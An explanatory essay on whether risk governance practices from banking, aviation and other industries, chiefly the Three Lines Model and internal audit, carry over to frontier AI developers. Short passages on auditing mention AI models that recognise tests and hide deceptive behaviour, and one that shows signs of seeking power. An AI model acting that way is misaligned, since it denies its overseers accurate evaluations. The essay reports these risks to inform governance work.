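# Do findings on risk governance from other industries apply to AI companies?

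## The question and the terms it uses

Risk governance is the set of roles, reporting lines and checks that determine who manages a company's risks and who verifies that they do. Banks, airlines, drug makers and other firms have developed these arrangements over decades, and researchers have studied how well some of them work. Whether those findings apply to companies that build AI is in dispute.

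In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett looked for evidence that the Three Lines Model, a popular risk governance scheme, reduces risk, and found no good studies of it. He added that even if there were better evidence from other industries, it might be of little use to AI companies. He wrote that AI companies differ in structure from other companies because they have a special focus on research, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, so its risks are broader than those of other products and services. He also argued that how much the model reduces risk probably depends most on how a company implements it, so an AI company should ask how to implement it well rather than whether it works.

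A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Its makers cannot list in advance all the places where it may do harm, because customers keep finding new uses for it. Research intensity is a company's spending on research and development as a share of its revenue, and is a common measure of how much the company focuses on research.

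Schuett said only that findings "might not generalize", and he did not explain how a focus on research or a broad range of risks would make an auditor or a risk committee less useful. His point about implementation, by contrast, is not specific to AI. If most of the effect comes from how a company sets up the scheme, then a finding from one bank is a poor guide to other banks too.

### One company and one risk

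Third-party harm is harm that a company causes to people outside it. For example, a hypothetical maker of insulin pumps faces the risk that a software update will cause some pumps to deliver too much insulin. The company would lose money on a recall, but patients would suffer the worst of the harm.

The head of pump software owns this risk. She decides which tests an update must pass, and she is accountable if a bad update goes out. A small risk team, which has no sales targets, helps her with methods that her engineers lack. It also tells her when her tests are inadequate, for instance because they leave out patients who change the settings by hand. The company's internal auditor picks ten recent updates and checks whether the required tests were done, whether the risk team objected to anything, and how any objections were handled. He does not test the pumps or the software himself.

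The board of directors then receives two accounts. The chief executive reports that forty updates went out during the year and that one led to a recall. The auditor reports directly to the board that in three of his ten cases the engineers released the update before the risk team had replied. Schuett notes that outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. The auditor gives them an account that the executives did not write.

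In a bank, this reporting is more formal. The Basel Committee, the body of supervisors that sets international standards for banks, provides for two separate board committees in its current guidance, *Corporate governance* (2026). The audit committee receives the main audit reports and makes sure that managers correct weaknesses promptly. The risk committee hears regularly from the chief risk officer about the bank's current risks, any breaches of its limits, and the plans for dealing with them. But *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015), which drew on 61 interviews and 17 weeks of observation in large London financial institutions, found that getting accurate and complete information to the people who oversee risk was a continuous struggle.

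### The Three Lines Model

The pump maker's arrangement is a small version of the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, the profession's own association, publishes the model and last revised it in 2020. In that version a governing body, usually the board, answers to stakeholders for the oversight of the organisation and hands the running of it to management. Management fills two of the lines:

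- People in first-line roles provide the products or services and manage the risks that come with them.
- People in second-line roles support the first line with expertise, monitor it and challenge it. Some of them look after one subject, such as legal compliance or information security. Others look after enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's risks together and not department by department.

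Internal audit is the third line. It gives the board independent assurance about the work of the first two lines, and outside auditors or regulators may provide further assurance.

The lines are roles rather than departments, so one team, or even one person, may hold both first-line and second-line roles. All three lines work at the same time. The first line remains responsible for a risk however many specialists the company hires. The second line is never fully independent of management, whoever it reports to, because its advice is part of how managers make decisions.

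Internal audit does have that independence under the IIA's requirements. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the auditors without managers present. The auditors have free access to people and data. They may not give assurance on any activity they run or have recently run, so if the board wants such assurance, it has to bring in a qualified outsider.

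Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two senses of "internal audit". In the loose sense, it is any audit by a company's own staff, such as one team of engineers examining another team's AI model. In the technical sense, which comes from corporate governance, it is a function inside the company, independent of senior management, that evaluates whether risk management, control and governance work and reports to the board. The empirical studies that Schuett reviews concern internal audit in the technical sense, which a company does not have merely because its engineers check one another's models.

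### How the model spread

Nobody is sure where the scheme came from. Schuett mentions theories that it originated in the military, in sport or in quality control, and places the first explicit mentions in 2003, in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority and a paper by Roman Kräussl. *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by FMSB, a standards body for the wholesale financial markets, also dates the scheme's appearance in firms to the early 2000s.

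The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the three lines model popular. Boards and senior managers had failed to consider the risks in their own strategies, and regulators who wanted stronger governance recommended the model, although its effectiveness was untested (Davies and Zhivitskaya, *Three Lines of Defence*, 2018). The IIA codified it in 2013. In the same year, a UK parliamentary inquiry into banking standards concluded that the system appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" (quoted in Rhizome, *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?*, 2019). The criticism did not slow adoption much. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) set out the risk management roles of the three lines, and the Committee's 2026 guidance keeps them.

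Schuett cites two surveys on how widely the model is used. In 2015, 75 percent of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals in 166 countries reported that their organisation followed it. In 2021, 88 percent of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland reported the same, as did 96 percent of those at financial institutions. Both surveys asked internal auditors, who have some stake in the answer. "Following" the model can also mean many things, and FMSB describes wide variation in how financial firms implement it. When the IIA revised the model in 2020, it dropped "defense" from the name because, it said, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA 2020).

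Banking has had a similar dispute about whether a general model fits a particular industry. The IIA intended its 2013 model for all kinds of organisations. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, objected that it ignored what distinguishes banks and insurers, which are closely supervised and whose failure can spread through the financial system. They wanted to count external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. The Basel Committee kept three lines, and the IIA included external assurance providers in its 2020 diagram, but not as a separate line.

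Two cases in the same paper bear on Schuett's point about implementation. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. Control staff opened several inquiries into irregularities in his trades, but they received untruthful replies and did not press him hard enough to learn the truth. At UBS, internal auditors reviewed the desk that traded derivatives on US mortgages and found weak controls, but they took months to finalise the report, and Arndorfer and Minto judge that the delay proved critical. Both banks had people in the roles that the model calls for, but those people did not carry out the roles well enough.

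### Three claims under one word

When someone applies a finding from banking to AI companies, banking is the source and the AI industry is the target. A claim of transfer is a claim that a finding from the source also holds in the target. People use the word "transfer" for claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that AI companies can copy the practice. Supporting it requires a clear description of the practice and a place for it in an AI company. Schuett supplies much of this by drawing up an organisation chart for an AI company. At a research lab, the senior researchers who lead projects would hold the lowest level of first-line responsibility. Risk managers and lawyers would form the second line, and a newly created audit team the third. Supporting the claim doesn't require studying the practice's effects, so the claim could be true even if a company copied the practice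 perfectly and gained nothing.

A stronger claim is that the practice will change risk in the same direction in the target as in the source. Supporting this claim requires a sound finding that the practice lowered risk in the source, and some reason to think that the conditions that made it work there, called support factors, are also present in the target. For audits, support factors include auditors who understand the work they audit and managers who act on what auditors report.

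The strongest claim is that the effect will also be similar in size. To support it, one has to know how large the effect was in the source and how strongly each support factor is present in both places.

The same arrangement can have an effect of a different size, or in the opposite direction, at another company, as an example with invented numbers shows. Without internal auditors, the pump maker's engineers would let 100 serious faults a year through to customers. Auditors spot the weak procedures behind 40 of them, and managers repair half of those in time, so 20 fewer faults get through. An AI company with the same 100 faults copies the arrangement exactly, but its auditors understand less of the work and spot the causes of only 10. Managers again repair half, so faults fall by 5. The effect is in the same direction but a quarter of the size. If the AI company's researchers also test less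 carefully because they are reassured that someone else is checking, and so let 8 additional faults through, the company ends up with 3 more faults than it had before it hired any auditors.

Each claim therefore needs the evidence for the one before it and something more, and a doubt about the size of an effect does not undermine the other two. This also explains how Schuett can doubt that findings generalise and, a page later, recommend that AI companies adopt the model. His doubt is about effects, while he bases his recommendation on the possibility of copying the model and on arguments, which he concedes are still theoretical, that it should help.

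How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. A board considering hiring an internal auditor needs to be fairly confident of the direction of the effect and have a rough idea that the benefit is worth the cost. A government that wanted to accept internal audit in place of outside inspection would also need to know the size of the effect, because it would be giving up one safeguard for another.

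The dispute matters most for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are three main positions. The first is that the findings apply, because a frontier AI developer is still a company with managers, deadlines and a board that depends on what it is told, and that it should use what other industries have learned before inventing anything new. The second is that AI companies are too different, because their research keeps producing risks that nobody has listed yet and their products spread those risks throughout the economy. The third is that each practice should be judged separately, by asking what it requires to work and whether an AI company can provide it.

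## The case that the findings carry over

People who want AI companies to adopt risk governance practices from banks and airlines base their case on similarities between the companies, not their products. In any large firm, the board sees little of the work at first hand, so directors depend on executives for information. The firm rewards many of its people for releasing products, and those who build a product judge its safety too generously. It also divides work among departments, and some risks go unmanaged because each department assumes another is handling them. These problems arise whatever the firm makes. If risk governance remedies these problems, then what banks have learned about it is useful to any company that shares them.

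Schuett has made this argument in detail, despite the doubt he raised in 2022. The first version of his article on internal audit appeared in 2023 as *AGI labs need an internal audit function*. AGI labs are organisations that say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett urges them to follow existing best practice in corporate governance instead of "reinventing the wheel". He does not expect this to be enough as they approach AGI, but he calls it an "obvious first step".

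### What the board does not know

A board sets the company's priorities, can replace the chief executive and is legally responsible for overseeing risk, yet it depends on the executives for most of what it knows about that risk. Schuett gives the example of a head of research whose career would benefit from releasing a new model, and who therefore has a reason to play down the model's risks and tell the board what it wants to hear. Schuett calls this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and has different interests.

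This description does not depend on what the company sells. According to their filings, firms as different as Alphabet, Goldman Sachs, Nvidia and American Airlines all seem to have internal audit teams. The directors of an AI developer may even be worse placed than those of a bank. Schuett notes that new capabilities can emerge unpredictably as models grow, so a director who understood last year's model may be wrong about this year's.

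A chief risk officer only partly solves the problem, because the officer is also an executive. In Schuett's scheme, the risk officer tells the board how high the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that assessment.

An auditor could, for example, check a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that, before a release, the safety team tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and tells the board that the model failed nearly every task and that the risk is low. Schuett lists four ways a risk assessment can go wrong. The team may overlook a risk, misjudge its likelihood or severity, accept too much risk, or rely on safeguards that do not reduce it enough. The auditor would look for each of these flaws, compare the methods the team used with those it should have used, and repeat part of the work. The auditor could also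 hire an outside red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or ask an engineer to break a safety policy on purpose to see whether anyone noticed.

In this invented case, he might find that the team had four days to do three weeks' work, and that it tested only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The low score would then be weak evidence of what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing its refusals. Schuett adds that a future model might recognise a test and pretend to be safe. The directors would learn none of this from the safety team's summary, even if everything in it were true.

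The auditor can also hear from people who would not dare to write to the board. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditor works outside the research lead's chain of command but inside the company, so the engineer can talk to the auditor without leaking secrets. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

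Internal audit can delay releases and meet resistance within the company. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks an internal audit team would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that repeating the assessment could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Executives and senior researchers may also find auditors annoying, or oppose them for fear of what they will discover. He argues that such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, the market value of its parent, Alphabet, fell by $100 billion. But investors saw those mistakes at once. A developer has less reason to expect such a loss when the harm falls on strangers years later, and so less reason of its own to wait.

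Internal auditors also find it hard to stay independent. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and recommends that developers also have external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. This is sensible, but it means a board cannot rely on internal audit alone, even for the independent assessment that is supposed to justify having it.

A lack of expertise is harder to remedy. Few people know both AI and internal audit, a profession that has traditionally concentrated on finance. Schuett writes that methods for auditing frontier AI do not yet exist and might quickly go out of date once they do. He suggests that developers train some experienced auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, and that they use AI tools to help both. He also warns that auditors from other industries, who are used to worrying about lawsuits and bad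 publicity, may not grasp how much is at stake, and that AI experts may not learn auditing fast enough. His proposals are a reasonable way to build a team, but a board that follows them still can't know in advance whether the team will be good enough.

### What 51 experts agreed to

Schuett supports his recommendation with an opinion survey he helped conduct. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and elsewhere to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and 51 replied. One statement was that labs should have an internal audit team, in the technical sense of the term. Eighty-six percent of respondents agreed (26 strongly and 18 somewhat), and three disagreed.

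That figure is less impressive beside the others. On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each statement, and internal audit ranked 36th of the 50 by mean rating. For third-party audits of models, 98 percent agreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement with all of them. It is easy to favour an audit team before learning what it will cost or how long it may delay a release.

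Enterprise risk management had much less support, at 57 percent. A quarter of the respondents answered "I don't know", and Schuett and colleagues think many of these people did not know what enterprise risk management was. The researchers had chosen respondents for their record in AI safety and governance, and they recommend that future surveys include experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such experts are relevant here because judging whether a practice will carry over takes some knowledge of the industry it comes from.

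AI company staff were more favourable than academics to the 50 practices taken together, but less favourable to internal audit. On a scale from -2 to 2, their mean rating for internal audit was 1.12, against 1.73 among academics. This would fit Schuett's expectation that the people being audited will find it a nuisance. But only 25 company employees took part, and Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single statement.

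A survey like this can show that a proposal is acceptable to people in the field, including many who would have to live with it. It also suggests that they don't consider AI companies so unusual that internal audit would be pointless there. But it can't show that internal audit would reduce risk, because none of the leading developers seemed to have such a team and respondents therefore had no results from AI companies to go on. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so anyone who agreed because an audit team would look responsible counts the same as someone who expected it to prevent an accident.

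### Failures that industries have in common

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for a different check, in which outside experts with deep access to confidential information examine a developer's safety and security claims. But they share the view that a developer has to judge whether its own system is too risky to release while competing for speed and market position, and that close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts. They look at finance, aviation and several other fields to find out what makes a check work or fail.

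Their most serious case from aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator inside the company, 39 percent perceived undue pressure from managers and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers who wanted to keep to the timetable often overruled technical experts who objected.

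People who argue that the findings carry over cite an example from finance, the energy company Enron, whose collapse led to stricter rules on auditors. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by displeasing Enron, and it could end up auditing work that it had helped to design.

Certifying an aircraft and auditing accounts are technically very different, yet at both Boeing and Enron the people doing the checking depended on the company they were checking. This is good support for the claim that the problem lies in organisations rather than in products. It also raises doubts about internal audit, because Boeing's representatives were employees, as internal auditors are, and Enron's auditor was an outsider, the kind of complement that Schuett recommends. Internal auditors do report to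 the board rather than to the managers who set the timetable, but Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of AI developers must be genuinely independent third parties.

Brundage and colleagues find methods in other industries that are worth copying. In the dairy trade, farmers test raw milk, processing plants test it again on arrival, and government regulators take random samples, so a later check may catch contamination that an earlier one missed. In penetration testing, a company hires skilled people to break into its computer systems, and they find weaknesses that a checklist would miss. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power study near-misses because these often come before real accidents. From these examples, Brundage and colleagues infer that AI developers need several layers of assessment, adversarial testing, and audits that cover the company's culture and governance as well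 as its models.

People who think the findings carry over also have some evidence from AI. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers had missed or left alone. The developers then fixed them. But testing models is a different task from auditing how a company manages risk.

Brundage and colleagues do not present any of these industries as a gold standard. They note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes. Well-known disasters are also limited as evidence, because they show how a compromised check fails but not how many accidents a sound one prevents.

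### Which industries to learn from

Malcolm Murray, head of research at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, makes a broader case in the AI Frontiers article *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025). He warns that AI companies are developing their practices in isolation, and that familiar activities such as risk assessment are given new names in AI guidelines. He considers the names merely confusing, and is more concerned that the resulting safety measures bear no relation to the size of the risk. Engineers who think about the technology first may underestimate a danger because they forget to ask what a malicious person would want to do with it, or overestimate the danger because they ignore the obstacles that person would face in the real world.

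Murray grants that AI risk is unusual because it changes quickly, often involves an adversary, covers many kinds of harm and affects society as a whole. But he thinks other disciplines have dealt with each of these traits: finance with speed, cybersecurity with adversaries, enterprise risk management with breadth and environmental risk management with harm to society. For example, he takes from finance the practice of making one person responsible for each type of risk and having these people meet regularly as a committee. This practice directly addresses risks that no single department covers. Murray wrote in 2025 that it was not standard for AI risks such as discrimination, malware and threats to national security. He also takes from enterprise risk management the practice of using internal and external auditors together, because their skills often differ.

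Matching industries to AI by trait, unlike a general appeal to learn from others, gives a reason for choosing one industry over another. But AI has all four traits and, as Murray says, no other single field does. For example, a committee that handles fast-moving risks well at a bank, where the money at stake is mostly the bank's own, may do less well when the losses fall on other people.

Murray thinks nuclear power is probably the wrong industry to learn from because its technology changes slowly. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, gives the same warning about reinventing the wheel but chooses nuclear energy as one of its four models, along with food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. People who agree that some findings carry over can therefore disagree about which industries to draw on. The sources for this view are also not entirely independent. Murray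 co-wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which also aims to close the gap between AI practice and established risk management. He and Noemi Dreksler, who worked on the expert survey, both contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Whether shared incentives are enough

Schuett admits that he has little evidence for the benefits he expects and bases his case on what he calls "abstract plausibility considerations". Studies in other industries link internal audit to outcomes such as better fraud prevention, but he has other benefits in mind for AI developers, and he repeats that the findings might not generalise.

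Shared incentives are enough to support part of the case. If a developer's directors depend for information on executives with interests of their own, the board has an information problem, and showing this doesn't require a study of banks. Shared incentives are also a good reason to think that an AI company can copy the practice and that the practice would serve a purpose there.

An argument from incentives is not enough to show that internal audit would lower risk at AI developers, because it does not establish whether four other conditions hold there. Auditors have to be competent and free to report, the board has to act on what they report, and the company has to have a remedy that works. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be less than a quarter.

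Anyone who argues that findings carry over because companies are organised in similar ways has to take the discouraging findings as seriously as the encouraging ones. Schuett doubts that internal audit would give an AI company a false sense of security, on the grounds that nobody there would regard it as a complete solution. But the British parliamentary inquiry of 2013 concluded that the three lines had apparently given banks a false sense of security.

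What the directors want also matters. Schuett is mainly concerned with harm to large groups of people and less with losses to the company, whereas Murray acknowledges that most risk management techniques evolved to protect a particular person or firm. Accurate information from an auditor helps if the board would act on a danger to the public once it knew about it, but the board can also decide to accept the danger.

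Even so, Schuett thinks a developer could get some of the value cheaply, for instance by having one or two employees do the job part-time, and he expects the benefits to outweigh the costs in most cases. Because this step is cheap and easy to reverse, a plausible mechanism may be reason enough to try it. Schuett also wants governments to regulate frontier AI, because he thinks developers should not be able to "grade their own homework".

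## The case that AI companies are too different

Schuett doubted that findings from other industries generalise to AI companies because these companies focus on research and the risks from AI are broad. A sceptic can add several other differences that are more damaging, because each one removes something that ordinary risk governance needs.

Managers at a bank or an airline list their risks, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and reduce any that exceed a set limit. The Three Lines Model sets out who does this work and who checks it, but it only helps if somebody knows how to do the work. The sceptic argues that nobody at a frontier AI developer yet knows how to do it for the worst risks, and that hiring a risk officer and a team of auditors would not change that.

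### No record of failures

Engineers usually estimate the chance of an accident from what has gone wrong before. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer contrasts this with AI in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The engineer says that safety engineers normally have years or decades of data and detailed models of how an industrial process can fail, whereas "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks". Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks that measure what a model can do, not how often people come to harm because of it.

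*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that little else is available to fill the gap. Databases of AI incidents exist, but many rely on voluntary reports and so may over-represent the cases that attract the most attention. For some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, there is no relevant history. In older industries, people know from long use how often a safeguard fails, but many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record in real conditions. A developer is therefore unsure how large a risk is and how much of it remains after the safeguards are in place.

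Without this data, AI companies can't carry out the second step, estimating the risk, and their second line is weaker too. A risk officer at a refinery can tell a manager that valves of a certain type stick more often than she assumed in her report. A risk officer at an AI company may only be able to answer the manager's guess with another guess.

Early aviation and nuclear power also had little failure data, and their engineers found ways to work around that. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Engineers also learned to calculate the chance of an accident that had never happened from the failure rates of the parts involved. If a pump fails on one flight in 10,000, and its backup fails just as often and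 independently, both will fail on about one flight in 100 million.

Researchers are trying something similar with AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and others that breaks a scenario into steps. In a ransomware attack on small firms, for instance, criminals have to collect email addresses, write malicious software and send convincing messages. The researchers estimate how often such attacks succeed without AI, use benchmarks to judge how much an AI model helps, and combine the estimates. They have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk.

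This reply works well for cyberattacks, because criminals carried them out long before they had AI, but it is weaker for harms without precedent. The MIRI engineer recalls that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They had no data on this either, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a more capable model will behave.

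### Risks that are not on the list

A company has to identify a risk before it can estimate it. Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies, in which a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen with no flow, more flow or less flow. This works because a plant has a known number of parts and each has an intended function. Ziosi and colleagues warn that methods designed for systems with clear boundaries can be hard to apply to general-purpose AI.

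A developer may also not know what its model can do. Schuett explains that overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, but that particular abilities can appear suddenly, though he notes that some researchers doubt this is a fundamental property of larger models. People may discover other abilities long after release, or add new ones by training the model further or connecting it to other software. Tests before release can miss these abilities if testers give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users do.

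This prevents companies from taking the first step, identifying the risk, and therefore from making anyone responsible for it. When a board approves a release, it has considered only the dangers that someone thought to include in its papers.

Companies in other industries also face risks they didn't foresee. Drug makers discover some side effects only after a medicine is on sale, so they collect reports from doctors and patients. An AI developer can likewise make someone responsible for finding dangers it hasn't yet identified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI's first safety framework provided for a team to do this. They scored the published frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Nine of the twelve scored zero for commitments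 to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. Since methods for finding such risks already exist, the low scores seem to reflect neglect more than the impossibility of the task.

Finding a danger late is even worse if the company can't withdraw the product. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy and the developer can't withdraw them.

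### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Older industries often have explicit criteria for tolerable risk, which state how likely a given harm may be over a given period. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

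AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to take certain measures, such as tighter security. For example, a developer might restrict access to any model that can guide a person with basic training through making a known toxin. This threshold does not measure how many people would try to make the toxin, how many would succeed or how many others would die. Two models with the same ability can pose very different risks if one is open to everybody and the other only to a few hospitals. A board told that a model is below the threshold therefore still does not know how much risk it is accepting.

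Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk between a new model and some baseline. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favours this measure over the total level of risk. But the increase should be stated as an absolute number, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is harder. Developers have compared new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models.

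If the baseline moves with every release, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. In a hypothetical case, the yearly chance of a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals is 10 in 1,000 before AI. A developer releases a new model every four months, provided it adds no more than 2 in 1,000 to the risk left by its predecessor. If each model adds exactly that much, the risk rises to 12, 14, 16, 18 and then 20 in 1,000. It doubles within sixteen months of the first release, although every model meets the developer's limit. A ceiling of 15 in 1,000 on the total risk would have blocked the third release.

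A rival might follow the same rule and release its models halfway between the first company's releases. If each company counts the other's latest model in its baseline, the risk reaches 20 in 1,000 after only eight months. An auditor who checked the releases against the companies' rules would find that every release complied.

Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They note that European transport regulation also compares new systems with old ones, under a principle whose French name means "globally at least as good". But that principle requires a new system to pose no more risk than the existing state of the art, so it would have ruled out even the developer's first release in the example.

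Capability thresholds and moving baselines therefore prevent a board from comparing risk with a limit, the step for which it is most directly responsible. But developers chose these measures and could choose others. A board could fix the baseline at a date before the company's first release and set a ceiling on the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues classify moving baselines as a shortcoming in implementation, but they classify the weak link between capability thresholds and actual harm as a conflict with established risk management, which is harder to resolve.

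In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry. Most AI developers set their own limits, and one company's limit would not stop its rivals from adding to the total risk. None of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 25 percent or higher for defining its risk tolerance. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

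### Auditing without a standard

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with a recognised accounting standard, but AI auditors have no equivalent standard for most dangers. Outside assessments of frontier models are increasingly common, but Ziosi and colleagues find little consensus on how to conduct them, what they should cover or what should follow from the results. The results may also depend on small differences in prompt wording, so two competent testers can reach different conclusions about the same model.

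This mainly affects the third line. An auditor can confirm that engineers ran a test, used the right version of the model and reported the result honestly, but not that the test measured the danger. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised a review by outsiders roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could find that the company followed all its rules without assessing whether the rules were any good.

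The problem is worse if a model behaves differently when someone tests it. The MIRI engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre that the driver notices only when she needs it. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by simulating a situation in which deception would benefit it. If it does deceive them, the failure is evident. But if they then train the model to pass such tests, it may become honest, or it may become better at recognising tests and concealing the behaviour. In the second case, the failure is now hidden, and the auditor will see only that the model's score has improved.

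An AI model may learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone at the company knowing. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, because they had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. But people at Volkswagen had installed the software and knew what it did, so an auditor could in principle have learned of it by questioning them. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and AI developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

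Auditors can do some useful work without a settled standard. Schuett suggests that they ask how the safety team decides which tests to run, find out what other developers test for and sit in on discussions of the results. They could also predict later results from earlier ones, to learn how far the tests generalise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whether people at the company look for hidden weaknesses before these cause an incident. These checks help to show whether the staff are careful, but they would not protect the company if a careful team used a bad test.

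### Critics who reject the comparison

Some writers think AI developers should not copy safety-critical industries at all. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes regulating AI models as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". The essay adds that companies design and test a pill for a specific use, while AI models are general-purpose tools. *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* calls the drug industry's approach "the wrong framework" and says the differences are "not just technical but existential". It also says many companies already take this approach to AI, with reviews between stages of development, testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

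AI companies change their models and rules so quickly that it is hard to keep assurance up to date. An auditor working to an annual plan may finish a report on a model that most customers have stopped using. The rules the auditor checks against may also change. Between February and August 2025, xAI rewrote its safety framework and, according to Stelling and colleagues, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

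But an auditor can examine the procedure for releasing models, which may outlast any one model. Traders at a bank change their positions many times a day, and internal auditors check the controls on trading without reviewing every trade. A fast-moving company may need auditors to work alongside each release, and a board that meets when decisions are due instead of every quarter. Both changes affect the schedule but not whom the auditors report to.

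Both essays are also about regulating products. A government licence that takes years would be a poor fit for a model that lasts months, but that doesn't affect whether a company's directors should hear from someone independent of the chief executive. Others who have studied the comparison are more hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses "quite optimistic" to describe work that draws on nuclear power and other high-risk sectors for domestic AI safety rules. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience with critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, to consider how that field might support AI developers' safety frameworks.

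The MIRI engineer agrees that traditional methods of risk assessment "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI, but reaches a very different conclusion than the essay against an FDA for AI does. Mature industries do not start operations unless they can guarantee their safety to the required level of confidence, so the engineer wants AI companies not to build such systems until people know how to do so safely. Accepting that AI is different therefore doesn't settle whether it calls for fewer restrictions or more.

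### Methods and organisation

Schuett's 2022 article covers only the organisational side of risk management, meaning who is responsible for what, and leaves out methods for identifying and assessing risks. Most of the differences the sceptic points to concern these methods, including missing failure data, unforeseen capabilities and unreliable tests. They do not directly contradict findings about internal audit or board committees, which concern organisation.

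*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves risk governance out of its scope, so its long list of difficulties is weaker evidence than it seems against applying other industries' governance findings to AI companies. The organisational problems it does cover are mostly failures to act. It classes the independence of outside assessors, and the oversight of models that a developer uses only internally, as shortcomings in implementation. The exception is the question of where one company's responsibility ends when others build on its model, which it treats as a challenge to established risk management.

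Stelling and colleagues find a similar division. They calculate that a company matching the best score among the twelve developers on every criterion would get 75 percent for risk governance but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. One interpretation they offer is that mature governance practices exist but developers have not adopted them, while the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

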